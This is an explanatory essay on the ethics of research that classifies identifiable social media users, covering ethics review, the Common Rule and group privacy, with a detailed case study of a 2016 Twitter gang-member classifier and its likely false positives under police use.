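# Research ethics of classifying identifiable people from social media: ethics review, consent and police use

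## What these studies do and who reviews them

Since the mid-2000s, researchers in computer science, public health and the social sciences have built programs that infer things social media users may never have stated. These programs, called classifiers, learn from labelled examples and then assign labels to new cases. A label is the category that a researcher or a classifier assigns to a person's account, such as "depressed", "Republican" or "gang member". The literature is large. In *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (2017), Cesare, Grant and colleagues reviewed 91 studies that inferred gender, age, race or ethnicity alone. Most of the accounts belong to real people, many of whom do not know they have been studied.

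### From accounts to labels

Researchers start by collecting accounts. They either recruit volunteers, who fill in a questionnaire and agree to share their posts, or gather public posts without contacting anybody. *Researching Mental Health Disorders in the Era of Social Media* (Wongkoblap, Vadillo and Curcin, 2017) reviews 48 studies, which include both methods. To gather public posts, a program searches for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with", followed by the name of a condition. This is cheaper and faster than recruiting. The platforms' rules also led researchers to use public posts, because Facebook required a user's consent before an app could take their data, while Twitter let developers collect public posts and lists of followers. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a later review of 47 studies, mostly on depression,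 found that nearly two thirds relied on Twitter.

Someone then has to decide which collected accounts have the trait. Often people read the posts and label them by hand. Other teams use a stand-in for the trait, such as a questionnaire score, a user's own mention of a diagnosis, or a hashtag. None of the 48 studies that Wongkoblap and colleagues reviewed drew on patients diagnosed by a doctor or psychologist, so "depressed" in this literature usually means a person scored high on a questionnaire or wrote something that sounded like depression.

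Next the researchers turn each account into features, which are measurements that a program can compare across accounts. From the text they might count how often a user writes "I" or "me", or how many words express negative emotion. They can also measure the colour, saturation and brightness of pictures, and map who follows and replies to whom. The map is useful because people who share a trait often cluster together. Even limited information can be enough to predict a trait. Cesare and colleagues describe one study that predicted gender with 71.4% accuracy from the colours of a Twitter profile.

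A learning algorithm then searches for the combination of features that best separates the accounts with the label from those without it. This step, called training, produces the classifier. To test it, the researchers run it on labelled accounts held back from training and compare its predictions with the labels. They commonly use ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the accounts into ten parts and train ten times, testing each time on the part they left out.

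The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all accounts that the classifier labels correctly, but it can mislead. If 5 users in 100 have depression, a program that labels nobody as depressed is 95% accurate but misses everyone who has depression. Researchers therefore also report precision, the share of people given the label who have the trait, and recall, the share of people with the trait whom the classifier finds. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

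Even a good F1 score mainly measures performance on accounts like those in the sample. About 80% of the studies that Cao and colleagues reviewed did not sample users at random from the population of interest, and about 17% did not properly separate training accounts from test accounts, which can make a classifier look better than it is. The evidence is therefore weakest for users unlike those in the study, who are the people a classifier would be used on if anyone deployed it.

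Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now make several of these steps unnecessary. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) took about 2,000 Reddit users who were well received in either a conservative or a Democratic forum and labelled them Republican or Democrat on that basis. They removed the comments from those two forums, gave the users' other comments to two models, and asked for the likelier party and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Neither model had been trained on labelled users for the task. Using comments from forums that were not about politics, the better model, GPT-4o, reached an average F1 score of 0.799 per user, where guessing would give 0.5. Guesses tended to be more confident when the comments included words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". On a second site, Debate.org, where users had stated their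 own party, the corresponding score was 0.685. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and much stronger models have since appeared, so these figures probably understate what is possible now. Lee and colleagues still needed labelled users to check the models' answers, a step that someone who only wants the labels can skip.

### What a label can cost

The harm a label can do depends on who obtains it. For political leaning, Lee and colleagues stress the risk of micro-targeting, in which campaigns tailor messages to what they have inferred about each voter. They add that being careful about what to post offers users limited protection, since someone who never posts about politics may still reveal their leaning.

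A health label can affect more of a person's life. Ford, Shepherd and colleagues (2021), in *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media*, report that patients and members of the public feared several consequences if someone traced sensitive health data back to them: trouble at work, loss of pension eligibility, more expensive insurance, and stigmatising judgements from the clinicians who treat them. These are fears rather than measured harms, and they come from research on medical records, but Ford and colleagues think social media users may share them. Unlike a medical record, an inferred label also has the drawback that no clinician has examined the person.

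Studies also often try to predict race, ethnicity and sexual orientation, where the obvious risk is discrimination. An employer or lender can discriminate without asking for these traits by name. Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, points to hiring software whose predictions can correlate with race or pregnancy without anyone intending it.

Labels for gang membership or extremism, like those of a 2016 classifier of gang members on Twitter, may be far more useful to a police force or an immigration agency than to an advertiser. A person given such a label could be put under surveillance, placed on a watch list or arrested, even if they merely share the slang, music or friends of gang members. People seldom see any of these labels, so they seldom get the chance to object. None of the 48 mental health studies showed participants what the classifier had predicted about them.

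### Ethics boards and the Belmont principles

An ethics board, a committee that reviews research on people, might be expected to weigh such harms. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB), and elsewhere often a research ethics committee. Before they begin, researchers send the board a description of the project, an assessment of the risks and the steps they will take to reduce them. The board can then approve the plan, require changes or reject it, as *Ethics of Open Data* (2022) explains.

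American boards trace their principles to a scandal. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, researchers followed the untreated disease in poor Black men and kept effective treatment from them long after it had become generally available. Congress created a national commission in 1974, and the commission's Belmont Report of 1979, which the US health department publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles:

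- Respect for persons: researchers should treat people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protect those whose capacity to decide is limited.
- Beneficence: researchers should do no harm, and should make the possible benefits of a study as large and its possible harms as small as they can.
- Justice: the benefits and burdens of research should fall fairly, so that researchers do not choose subjects merely because they are easy to reach or to manipulate.

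The Common Rule, a federal regulation, turns these principles into requirements. All three are clearly relevant to classification studies. For example, people with public Twitter accounts are about as easy to reach as any research subjects have ever been.

Ethics review seems to have been far from routine in the 48 mental health studies. Wongkoblap and colleagues found that 9 had approval from the researchers' own board and 8 reported informed consent. Some of the others reused data that a board had already approved for other researchers, so the figures do not mean that all the rest went unexamined. Training may partly explain the lack of review. Ford and colleagues note that medical researchers usually learn the ethics of research on human subjects, that computer scientists may not, and that text mining has a reputation as a low-stakes choice for student projects.

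### The people in the study and the people classified later

A classification study affects two groups of people. The studied users are those whose accounts the researchers use to train or test the classifier. The people classified later are those someone uses the finished classifier on, and most of them were never in the study.

Mühlhoff uses Facebook to illustrate this. If a small percentage of its more than two billion users state their sexual orientation on their profiles, the company has millions of examples, enough to train a model that predicts orientation from "likes". It could then apply the model to everyone else, including people who deliberately left the field blank. What a minority reveals thus determines what others can predict about the majority. In *AI models*, a heise online interview, Mühlhoff says that people who consent or object to the use of their data are in effect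 deciding for the whole community without knowing it.

Rules written to protect the users being studied can easily miss the people who are classified later. An ethics board asks whether the research subjects agreed, whether the study could distress them and whether their names might leak. A board could get satisfactory answers to all of this and still know nothing about the next person to receive the label. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, write that the American rules direct boards to risks to human subjects and not to risks to human society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) likewise describes boards as less concerned with a project's later applications than with its direct effects on subjects.

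This division of labour makes some sense in medicine, where the system developed. A drug trial also affects later patients, but a regulator examines the drug before they can get it, a doctor prescribes it, and they can refuse to take it. When somebody runs a person's account through a classifier, that person may have none of these protections.

The Belmont Report takes a wider view than this practice suggests. It recognises that the risks of research may fall on subjects' families, on "special groups of subjects in society" and on society at large, though it gives special weight to risks to the immediate subject. Its principles can therefore cover people who are classified later, but the rules and habits built on them mainly protect the research subject.

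### Why a label differs from a statistic

Research has always produced knowledge about people who took no part in it, but Mühlhoff argues that classifiers go further by making predictions about individuals. The finding that smokers get cancer more often describes a population, and nobody thinks that every smoker should have been asked for consent. However sound that finding is, it does not justify predicting that Alice, who smokes, will get cancer. Mühlhoff calls this step from the population to the person the "prediction gap". A classifier that marks one account as depressed gives an insurer or employer something to act on, which a study reporting more depressive language on Twitter in winter does not.

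Users also appear to distinguish between aggregate and individual use of their posts. Ford and colleagues summarise two studies with 26 participants each, one of people on a diabetes forum and one on monitoring mental health through Twitter. Participants were fairly comfortable with researchers using posts in aggregate, but those from the diabetes forum disagreed among themselves about the use of individual information.

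Mühlhoff considers a prediction about someone outside the dataset a breach of that person's privacy if it is made without their knowledge or against their will and could lead to unequal treatment, even if the prediction is wrong. Specialists in synthetic data, which are artificial records made to resemble real ones, took a different view in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025). Of 13 panellists, 11 agreed that the risk of disclosing someone's attributes meaningfully applies only to people in the dataset. They were deciding what a technical measure should count, a narrower question than who can be harmed. The statement they endorsed leaves accurate predictions about people outside the dataset to "a broader ethical framework" under the heading of group privacy.

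Group privacy is the idea that a group has its own interest in what others infer about it and how they use those inferences, beyond each member's control of their own data. The group may be familiar, such as an ethnic minority, or exist only because an algorithm sorted people together, such as all users whose posts resemble those of known gang members. People in the second kind of group usually do not know they belong to it, so they cannot speak up for it. *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* recommends that ethics boards check for safeguards of group privacy as well as individual privacy. Mühlhoff prefers not to base the argument on groups, because a prediction can wrong a single person whether or not others are treated the same way.

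### Dual use

Most researchers who build these classifiers mean to do good with them, for instance by finding people at risk of suicide early enough to help. The same work can also serve harmful purposes, a problem known as dual use. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed researchers and practitioners who work on language technology and received 48 complete responses. 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, 46% thought about it often or always, and nearly a third took no steps against misuse. The sample is small and probably drew people interested in the subject, so the field as a whole may well pay less attention to dual use.

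Kaffee and colleagues define dual use more narrowly, as the malicious reuse of work that its makers developed without harmful intent. Their definition focuses on what they call "violence" and sets aside "sanction", meaning harm that those in power consider justified, such as a government penalty. They also exclude tools whose primary purpose is already harmful, and give the example of software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Under this definition, a police force that used a university's classifier to choose whom to investigate might not count as dual use, since the force would consider its action legitimate. The broader definition suits classifiers of people better, because people often dispute whether such a use is legitimate.

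A study that builds a classifier from social media accounts may be subject to several safeguards, including ethics review, consent, the removal of names and limits on who may have the data. Each protects someone, but the central question is which of them, if any, covers harm that the finished classifier does to the people it later classifies.

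## A worked case: the 2016 classifier of gang members on Twitter

In *Finding Street Gang Members on Twitter* (2016), Balasuriya, Wijeratne and colleagues at Wright State University trained a classifier to distinguish gang members' accounts from other accounts. They worked under the rules of an ethics board, withheld names, and said they hoped to help the police monitor gangs.

### Finding and labelling the accounts

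Gang members make up such a small share of Twitter users that a random sample of accounts would contain hardly any. The year before, part of the same team had avoided this problem by focusing on a single Chicago gang. In *Analyzing the Social Media Footprint of Street Gangs*, Wijeratne, Doran and colleagues (2015) collected the profiles of 91 members by searching for words they used to identify themselves. A classifier trained on those profiles might have learned little beyond that gang's local slang, so for the 2016 study the researchers wanted accounts from all over the country.

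The researchers started from two Chicago hashtags, #BDK and #GDK, which stand for "Black Disciple Killers" and "Gangster Disciples Killers" and mark the user as an enemy of those gangs. In the profiles that used them, they noticed other hashtags that gang members elsewhere in the United States also seemed to use. These were #FreeDaGuys, for friends in jail, #RIPDaGuys, for friends who had died, #FuckDaOpps, and a call for a friend's release that contains the n-word. By searching profile descriptions for these hashtags, they found 280 of the 400 accounts they eventually labelled as gang members.

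The hashtags are weaker evidence of gang membership than they may seem, because people can grieve for a murdered friend without belonging to a gang. Balasuriya and colleagues found relatives and followers of gang members posting the same hashtags. The meaning of "opps" is also uncertain. The team read it as opponents in general in 2015 and as police officers in 2016.

Another 22 accounts belonged to rappers with gang ties, whom the team looked for using a list of rappers murdered in 2015. The last 98 were found among the accounts that already labelled users retweeted or followed, and among their followers. The researchers expected gang members to associate with one another, but most of the accounts they checked this way did not belong to gang members. The researchers describe the others as family members, hip-hop artists, women and accounts with pornographic content. Listing women as a kind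 of non-member is odd, and *Finding Street Gang Member Profiles on Twitter* (Balasuriya, 2017), a master's thesis on the same data, mentions a known female gang member in Chicago.

The researchers checked every candidate by eye, looking at the profile picture, background image, and recent tweets and photographs for signs such as guns, stacks of cash, hand gestures, threatening slang, and messages of support for people in prison. They labeled an account "gang" only if its images, words and tweets all indicated gang membership. Balasuriya and colleagues concede that this involved "a degree of subjectivity", but believe that any reasonable analyst would have agreed with them. They do not report how often two analysts agreed, and they describe no check against court records or contact with the people concerned.

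The team could measure the classifier only against these labels. Suppose a teenager who belongs to no gang poses with hand signs, mourns a friend who was shot and posts threats to look tough. The researchers would probably have labelled that account "gang", and a classifier that did the same would have been marked correct. The scores therefore measure how well the classifier reproduces the researchers' judgement, which may or may not be close to how well it detects gang membership.

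For comparison, the team collected accounts of people who were not in gangs. It took 2,000 from a random sample of tweets, keeping only users who gave a location in the United States. It added 865 harder cases that had turned up in the hashtag searches but that the researchers judged not to be gang members. These users might curse at the police, or write like the friends and neighbours of gang members. Including them was a good decision, because without them the classifier could have done well just by distinguishing the language of certain neighbourhoods from that of the rest of the country. The complete dataset held 3,265 accounts and about 8 million tweets.

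### Features, algorithms and scores

Before training, the researchers deleted their search terms from the text, so that the classifier could not simply rediscover them. They then measured five types of feature:

- the words in a user's tweets
- the words in the profile description
- the emoji in the tweets
- tags such as "bullet" or "beach" that Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, attached to the profile and cover pictures
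- the words in the descriptions of YouTube videos the user had linked to, and in the comments under them.

The comments are strange to include, because a user's label could then depend partly on what strangers had typed under a music video.

Some differences between the gang and non-gang accounts were large. Curse words made up 5.72% of the words in the gang accounts, about five times the average for Twitter. About 32% of the gang accounts had put a police emoji next to a pistol emoji, compared with about 1% of the non-gang accounts. Roughly half of the gang accounts had linked to a YouTube video, and about three quarters of those links were to hip-hop, gangster rap or related material.

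The team trained four standard algorithms on these features. Naive Bayes treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. Logistic regression adds up the weighted features. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The scores below come from ten-fold cross-validation on all 3,265 accounts. The false positive rate is the share of non-gang accounts that the classifier wrongly labelled "gang".

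| Algorithm | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 37.2% | 93.9% | 0.5312 | 22.1% |
| Support vector machine | 64.4% | 67.9% | 0.6583 | 5.3% |
| Logistic regression | 72.5% | 68.8% | 0.7038 | 3.6% |
| Random forest | 87.9% | 63.7% | 0.7364 | 1.2% |

Naive Bayes found nearly all the gang accounts, but almost two thirds of the accounts it flagged were not gang accounts. The average of its precision and recall is 0.66, but its F1 score is 0.53. For the random forest, the F1 formula gives 2 × 0.879 × 0.637 ÷ (0.879 + 0.637), or about 0.74. The reported figure is slightly lower because the team averaged the scores from ten rounds of testing.

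Balasuriya and colleagues preferred the random forest partly because of its low false positive rate. They were willing to miss some gang members to label fewer innocent people, arguing that a police investigation "may go awry" if officers watch an innocent person because the classifier flagged them. The preference is sensible, but they describe the harm mainly in terms of the investigation rather than the innocent person.

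Their headline result, an F1 score of 0.7755, comes from a random forest trained and tested on the 1,358 accounts that had every type of feature. The team calls this an ideal case, since many accounts lack YouTube links or a profile description. It also reports a 7.28% improvement over a classifier that used only the words in tweets, but it tested that classifier on all the accounts, so some of the gain may come from the difference in accounts. On the full set, the four additional types of feature raised F1 only from 0.7229 to 0.7364, so rap videos and emoji, which attracted much of the later criticism, seem to have contributed little.

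### The test on Los Angeles and Chicago

The researchers next ran the random forest classifier on people who were not in its training data. They captured live tweets from Los Angeles and from ten Chicago neighbourhoods known for gang activity, then downloaded up to 3,200 tweets from each account they found. This gave them 24,162 accounts, 15,662 from Los Angeles and 8,500 from Chicago.

That was too many accounts to label by hand, so the researchers read only the ones the classifier had flagged. They do not report how many it flagged. Readers cannot calculate the classifier's precision on these accounts, because the researchers did not count how many of the flagged users they thought were really in gangs. Readers cannot calculate its recall either, because the researchers did not look for gang members among the unflagged accounts. The only accuracy figures for this classifier come from the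 3,265 accounts that the researchers had selected and labelled themselves.

The researchers reported that the flagged accounts shared several features with the gang accounts, such as weapons in pictures, gang names in profile descriptions and frequent cursing. This is weak confirmation, since the classifier had picked the accounts for features like these. The researchers also admitted that some cases were "less obvious" because the users used the same emoji and curse words as gang members, but neither their pictures nor the content of their tweets indicated a gang.

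The 24,162 users were part of the study and also the first people on whom anyone used the finished classifier. They were included only because they had tweeted from a particular place.

### From the study to a million accounts

In the study, about 12% of the accounts carried the "gang" label. The share is far lower on Twitter as a whole, so an account flagged there is less likely to belong to a gang member. Balasuriya and colleagues put the number of gang members in the United States at over 1.23 million, or about 0.4% of the population. The paper does not estimate how the classifier would perform at that base rate, but it gives enough figures to calculate this.

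If 4,000 of a million accounts belong to gang members, the random forest, with a recall of 0.6374, finds about 2,550 of them. It also wrongly flags about 1.19% of the 996,000 people who are not in gangs, or about 11,850 people. Of the roughly 14,400 flagged accounts, 18% belong to gang members. If gang members are rarer on Twitter than in the population, at 0.1% of accounts, that share falls to 5%.

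| Accounts screened | Gang members flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's 3,265 accounts, 12.3% gang | 255 | 34 | 88% |
| 1 million accounts, 0.4% gang | 2,550 | 11,850 | 18% |
| 1 million accounts, 0.1% gang | 640 | 11,890 | 5% |

The classifier has the same error rates in all three rows. Its precision drops because there are many more non-members to flag wrongly for each gang member it could flag correctly. At these error rates, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only where more than about 1.8% of accounts belong to gang members.

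The 18% is an illustration, and the true figure could be quite different, mainly because of the 865 hard cases. They made up 30% of the non-gang accounts in the study, far more than their share of Twitter users in general could be. If most of the 34 errors were among them, the classifier would make fewer mistakes with random accounts. If the false positive rate were a tenth as high, precision at a base rate of 0.4% would be about 68%.

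By the same reasoning, the classifier could wrongly flag people who live near gangs more often than others. If all 34 errors fell on the hard cases, the false positive rate among them was 3.9%. Police would be most likely to use such a tool in neighbourhoods where many people resemble the hard cases. At that rate, in a neighbourhood with 10,000 accounts, 2% of them belonging to gang members, the tool would flag about 385 other residents along with 127 gang members. Balasuriya and colleagues do not say how the errors were distributed between the random accounts and the hard cases, and they give no error rates by race or age, so it is hard to know who would be wrongly flagged most often.

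A higher F1 score would not necessarily mean that fewer people are wrongly flagged. In a companion paper, *Word Embeddings to Enhance Twitter Gang Member Profile Identification*, Wijeratne, Balasuriya and colleagues (2016) replaced word counts with word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. Balasuriya's thesis gives the best F1 score from this method as 0.7835, higher than both earlier results. The new classifier found more gang members, with a recall of 73%, but its false positive rate was 1.85%, more than one and a half times the random forest's 1.19%. In the example of a million accounts at a base rate of 0.4%, it would wrongly flag about 18,400 people instead of 11,850, and precision would fall to 14%.

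### The police, the funders and the ethics board

The classifier's declared purpose was police use. Balasuriya and colleagues write that finding gang members' profiles automatically "can enable better surveillance of gang members on social media", and that neighbourhoods would be safer if the police had intelligent tools for the job. In the 2015 paper, Wijeratne and colleagues had designed a platform to help justice agencies map the structure of gangs, follow their opinion leaders and anticipate crimes. The platform needed a supply of gang members' accounts, which the classifier was meant to provide automatically. Wijeratne and colleagues also suggested that gang members' online contacts could be "potential witnesses or informants" in an investigation, so a wrong label might also bring a user's friends to the attention of the police.

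The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Department of Justice, provided some of the funding. The researchers also acknowledge a National Science Foundation grant for detecting harassment and a National Institutes of Health grant on depression and healthcare use. They do not say which grant paid for what, and they add the usual disclaimer that their opinions are not those of the funders.

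The justice grant was probably part of a local programme against gun and gang violence. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Southern District of Ohio FY 4 Project Safe Neighborhoods Initiative* (2014) describes a $500,000 award, led by the US Attorney, to identify the juveniles in the Dayton area most at risk of committing a violent offence or becoming the victim of one. It names Wright State as a partner and mentions "a comprehensive social media tool". The award number differs from the one in the gang study, so the connection is an inference. The Dayton Daily News' *Springtime in Westwood* gives it some support by identifying the award's lead researcher as Jack Dustin, a co-author of the 2015 paper. In both accounts, however, the programme planned to use social media to measure whether it was working, which is very different from identifying individual gang members.

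The description of the classifier's users also changed over time. The 2016 paper focuses on the police, and Balasuriya's 2017 thesis names social workers alongside them. In *Gang guidance* (2018), an article on Wright State University's website, the researchers hoped that social workers would use the tool to step in before violence occurred, and the article does not mention police use. The team may well have changed its mind about who should have the classifier, but nothing in the method ties it to one profession, and police could use the same list of accounts to decide whom to watch.

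The researchers mention an institutional review board (IRB) twice in the 2016 paper, both times in connection with naming people. Under a picture of two Twitter profiles, they say that an IRB prohibits them from revealing personally identifiable information. The profiles belonged to two dead men, and their handles are visible. The researchers justify printing the handles by saying that widely read publications had already revealed them and that the team had not collected them for the study. The Common Rule, in any case, counts only living people as human subjects. Later, the researchers cite the IRB as their reason for not giving names or specific details of the accounts that the classifier flagged in Los Angeles and Chicago.

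Yet they printed sample tweets, including some from those flagged accounts, and sample profile pictures of people they had labelled as gang members. Readers can sometimes use a search engine to trace a quoted tweet to its author. In 2015 the team had slightly altered the tweets it quoted to prevent this, but the 2016 paper does not mention any such change.

Despite any gaps, the rule on names protected the studied users from readers of the paper. A police officer could not have used the paper to find out which accounts in Chicago the classifier had flagged. People classified later would not have this protection, because a police force would run the classifier to get names. Balasuriya and colleagues do not mention any condition from the board on who could use the classifier or for what purpose, or say whether the board discussed the subject.

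### The exchange in Motherboard

Criticism came from outside the review process. Motherboard, the technology site of the magazine *Vice*, reported that the classifier could identify gang members "with 77 percent accuracy". That figure is the classifier's F1 score. Its accuracy on the same accounts works out at about 95%, though a classifier that labelled nobody a gang member would have been 87% accurate.

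Motherboard consulted Desmond Patton, a professor of social work at Columbia University who also uses algorithms on social media, but to identify young people at risk. Patton has employed former gang members to interpret tweets, an approach that *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (2022) describes. Patton's main objection was that young people in violent neighbourhoods may imitate gang members and "talk tough" online to stay safe, because looking weak is dangerous. Patton also pointed out that millions of people of all kinds post rap music, and said that understanding a post takes local knowledge. Patton thought researchers should focus less on labelling groups and more on what shapes behaviour.

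Amit Sheth, a co-author of the study, replied that no single feature would lead the classifier to label someone a gang member. Listening to gangster rap only "increases a possibility" of a gang association, he said, and the good results came from combining many signs. Sheth cited a paper whose lead author was Patton, but Motherboard noted that the paper does not state that listening to rap or posting links to it makes gang membership more likely.

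Sheth is right about how the classifier works, and a sign can be useful evidence without being conclusive, but the reply does not fully answer Patton's objection. Someone who imitates gang members to stay safe is likely to copy their slang, poses and emoji, so combining these signs does not help much. The 865 hard cases are a better answer, because they trained the classifier to distinguish gang members from people who resemble them. But the researchers had separated the two groups by appearance, so a convincing imitator would have ended up among the 400 labelled as gang members. The team has a partial defence on local knowledge. It avoided local terms when it searched for accounts, but the classifier could still learn from any local words in the tweets.

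Patton's view of online toughness has independent support. In *Study*, a report on gangs and social media by the Chicago radio station WBEZ, the sociologist Stuart said that people affiliated with gangs post hundreds of insults and threats every day and that few lead to violence. Stuart described a young man who posted a menacing picture of himself on a street corner. A rival mocked it by reposting it beside a photograph of the young man smiling in an oversized tuxedo before a school dance. A police spokesman responded that people had been shot after taunting rivals online. Both statements can be true, but if most threats are for show, a classifier that learns from threatening language will flag many people who are not about to hurt anyone.

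Motherboard published two corrections. It had wrongly stated that the study was not peer reviewed, when Balasuriya and colleagues had presented it at a refereed conference in August 2016. It had also confused the criteria for choosing the training accounts with the features that the classifier picked out. Motherboard now said that the owners of the training accounts did identify themselves as gang members in their text, and it deleted a passage that had assumed otherwise. It also linked to the team's full response.

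The second correction weakens the case against the training labels but does not refute it. The 2016 paper does not list self-identification among the things the researchers checked. In the thesis, Balasuriya gives a nearly identical description but adds self-identification as one of several signs they looked for. People may also claim to be in a gang when they are not, for the reason Patton gives. The correction also does not apply to people classified later, because the classifier can flag them even if they have never claimed to be in a gang.

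Motherboard also compared the classifier with CalGang, a database of supposed gang members in California. According to the magazine, people had been added to CalGang for years because of superficial signs such as tattoos and clothing, so it included many who were not gang members but whom the police might treat as if they were. The signs on Twitter, such as hand gestures and emoji, are similar. A classifier is also much faster, and can go through a million accounts without an officer meeting any of the people behind them.

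Balasuriya and colleagues foresaw some of this danger. They write that flagged profiles "demand further investigation and extensive evidence from other sources" before anyone draws a firm conclusion, above all in police work. If officers followed that advice, they might never arrest someone because of a wrong label. But they would have to investigate everyone flagged to find the errors, and at a precision of 18% that would mean investigating more than four non-members for every gang member.

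## When public posts count as human subjects research

Wright State's ethics board restricted what the gang researchers could reveal about the people they had labelled. Many similar studies never reach a board. American rules require review only for research on human subjects, and someone whose public posts end up in a dataset may not count as one. That depends on a few definitions in the Common Rule, which boards interpret differently.

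### The definitions and exemptions

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. The American Association of University Professors has noted that universities often apply it to all their research on people. According to *Exploring Ethics*, an article on digital health firms, the law does not always require companies to get ethics board approval for research without federal funding. A firm might therefore build the same classifier as a university without any ethics review.

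The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018) contains the revised text, which took general effect for new studies on 21 January 2019. A board can work through it as a series of questions:

1. Is the project research? It must be a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".
2. Is the person alive? Only "a living individual" can be a human subject.
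3. Does the researcher intervene in the person's life or interact with them? Interaction includes any communication. If the researcher gathers information this way, the person is a human subject. If not, the next two questions decide.
4. Is the information private? It is if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people "can reasonably expect that no observation or recording is taking place". It is also private if someone gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it "will not be made public", as with a medical record.
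5. Is the information identifiable? It is if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out.
6. Does an exemption apply?

The definition of research excludes information collected "by or for a criminal justice agency" under legal authority and solely for criminal justice purposes. It also excludes authorised intelligence and homeland security operations. A police force that runs a published classifier on a city's accounts is therefore probably not doing research, so the people it classifies would not count as human subjects and an ethics board would have nothing to review.

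For the studied users, the main difficulty is question 4. A public tweet hardly seems private, but the rule also covers a researcher who "generates" identifiable private information. The older definition, which Proferes and Walker quote in *Researcher Views and Practices around Informing, Getting Consent, and Sharing Research Outputs*, mentioned only obtaining it. A classifier may use public posts to infer something the user never told anyone. If a prediction of depression counts as private information, the user is a human subject even though every post was public.

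The rule's definition of private information does not settle whether a prediction about a person counts. It describes two kinds of information, both of which are things a person did or disclosed, and a prediction is neither. But the definition uses the word "includes", which leaves room for other kinds. The rule also requires federal agencies to assess regularly whether particular techniques generate identifiable private information, and to publish a list of those that do. Agencies could use that list to bring classification under review. They can also change what the rule covers, without changing its wording, by issuing guidance that reinterprets "identifiable".

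Two exemptions are relevant to public posts. The first, in section 46.104(d)(2), covers surveys, interviews and "observation of public behavior". It applies if the researchers record the information in a way that does not readily identify anyone, or if disclosure would not expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. If neither is true, a board can still exempt the study after a limited review.

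The other exemption, in section 46.104(d)(4), covers "secondary research", which reuses information produced for another purpose. It applies if the identifiable private information is "publicly available", or if the researchers record it without identifying anyone, do not contact the subjects and do not re-identify them. A post could be both private and publicly available if its author meant it for a small circle but anyone can open it. Researchers who rely on public availability do not have to show that disclosure would be harmless.

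### A gang label and a health label

The gang researchers worked under the older version of the rule, but their study shows how much depends on how a board reads the newer one. The study was clearly research and had some federal funding. Dead people's accounts would not count, and the team contacted nobody. A board could then conclude that because tweets are public, the study had no human subjects to protect.

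A board that regarded the label "gang member" as private information would next have to consider the exemptions, because handles and photographs make many of the users identifiable. Because someone could be arrested or lose their job if the label were disclosed, the exemption for public behaviour would require a limited review unless the team removed the identities from its records. Exemption through limited review is not available when the subjects are children, as some gang members are. The exemption for publicly available information has no such restriction, but it is an awkward fit because the posts are public and the label is not. Depending on how a board reads the rule, the same study could fall outside it, be exempt or need review.

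The method of collection matters more when the label concerns health. Researchers who recruit volunteers to fill out a depression questionnaire interact with them, which makes the volunteers human subjects. There is no such interaction when researchers search Twitter for "I was diagnosed with depression", and the users they find have announced the diagnosis themselves. The case for review is stronger for users who never mentioned an illness but whom the classifier marks as depressed, because their label resembles an entry in a medical record, which is the rule's example of private information.

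Where the posts appeared can also matter. The College of Charleston's *Guidance on Research using Social Networking Sites* states that people in a private Facebook group with thousands of members have no expectation of privacy. People in a large support group for an illness might still expect privacy.

### Carnegie Mellon's three conditions

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, built software that finds code words for drugs, weapons and sex in online posts and works out what they mean. They relied on guidance that Carnegie Mellon University's board had given for earlier studies of anonymous online marketplaces. Under it, the analysis of users' posts is not human subjects research if three conditions hold:

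- The posts are on public forums and did not result from direct interaction with the researchers.
- No private identifiers or personally identifiable information are associated with them.
- The research does not correlate different public sources to infer private data.

The last condition seems to be aimed at work such as matching a username on a drug forum with a Facebook profile. A classifier can do something similar statistically. The gang classifier combined tweets, pictures and YouTube comments to infer gang membership, which many of the users it was run on had not stated. On a natural reading, this breaks the condition, although a board might reply that gang membership is not private when people display gang signs in public.

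If "different public sources" means different websites, a classifier that reads only tweets might meet the condition on combining sources and still infer just as much. GPT-4o guessed which party a Reddit user favoured from Reddit comments alone. The condition is therefore better suited to detecting combined sources than inference. This may not matter for most classifiers of people, because accounts with names and faces already fail the condition on identifiers. A study that fails can still be exempt, so it does not necessarily need a full review.

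### The audit of a police monitoring tool in Corvallis

Oregon State University's ethics review board treated a study of public tweets as human subjects research. The study, Borradaile and Burkhardt's *Whose Tweets are Surveilled for the Police* (2020), examined DigitalStakeout, a commercial program that police use to monitor social media. In 2017 the team asked ten agencies for the program's logs. Several refused, but police in Corvallis supplied 7,240 links to posts that the program's automated searches had flagged over 13 months. The team wanted to know whose posts had been flagged and why.

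It concentrated on the 2,932 posts from Twitter. Some logs for the search labelled "Narcotics" listed the keywords, and the researchers inferred others by looking for words that appeared in flagged tweets but not in other tweets sent from the area in the same period. Many keywords were nearly useless for finding drug crime. "Broken" flagged 178 tweets from a weather bot reporting broken clouds, "hop" flagged only local breweries, and "bowl" flagged bowling and bowls of food. Of 56 groups of keywords, 15 concerned marijuana, which was legal in Oregon.

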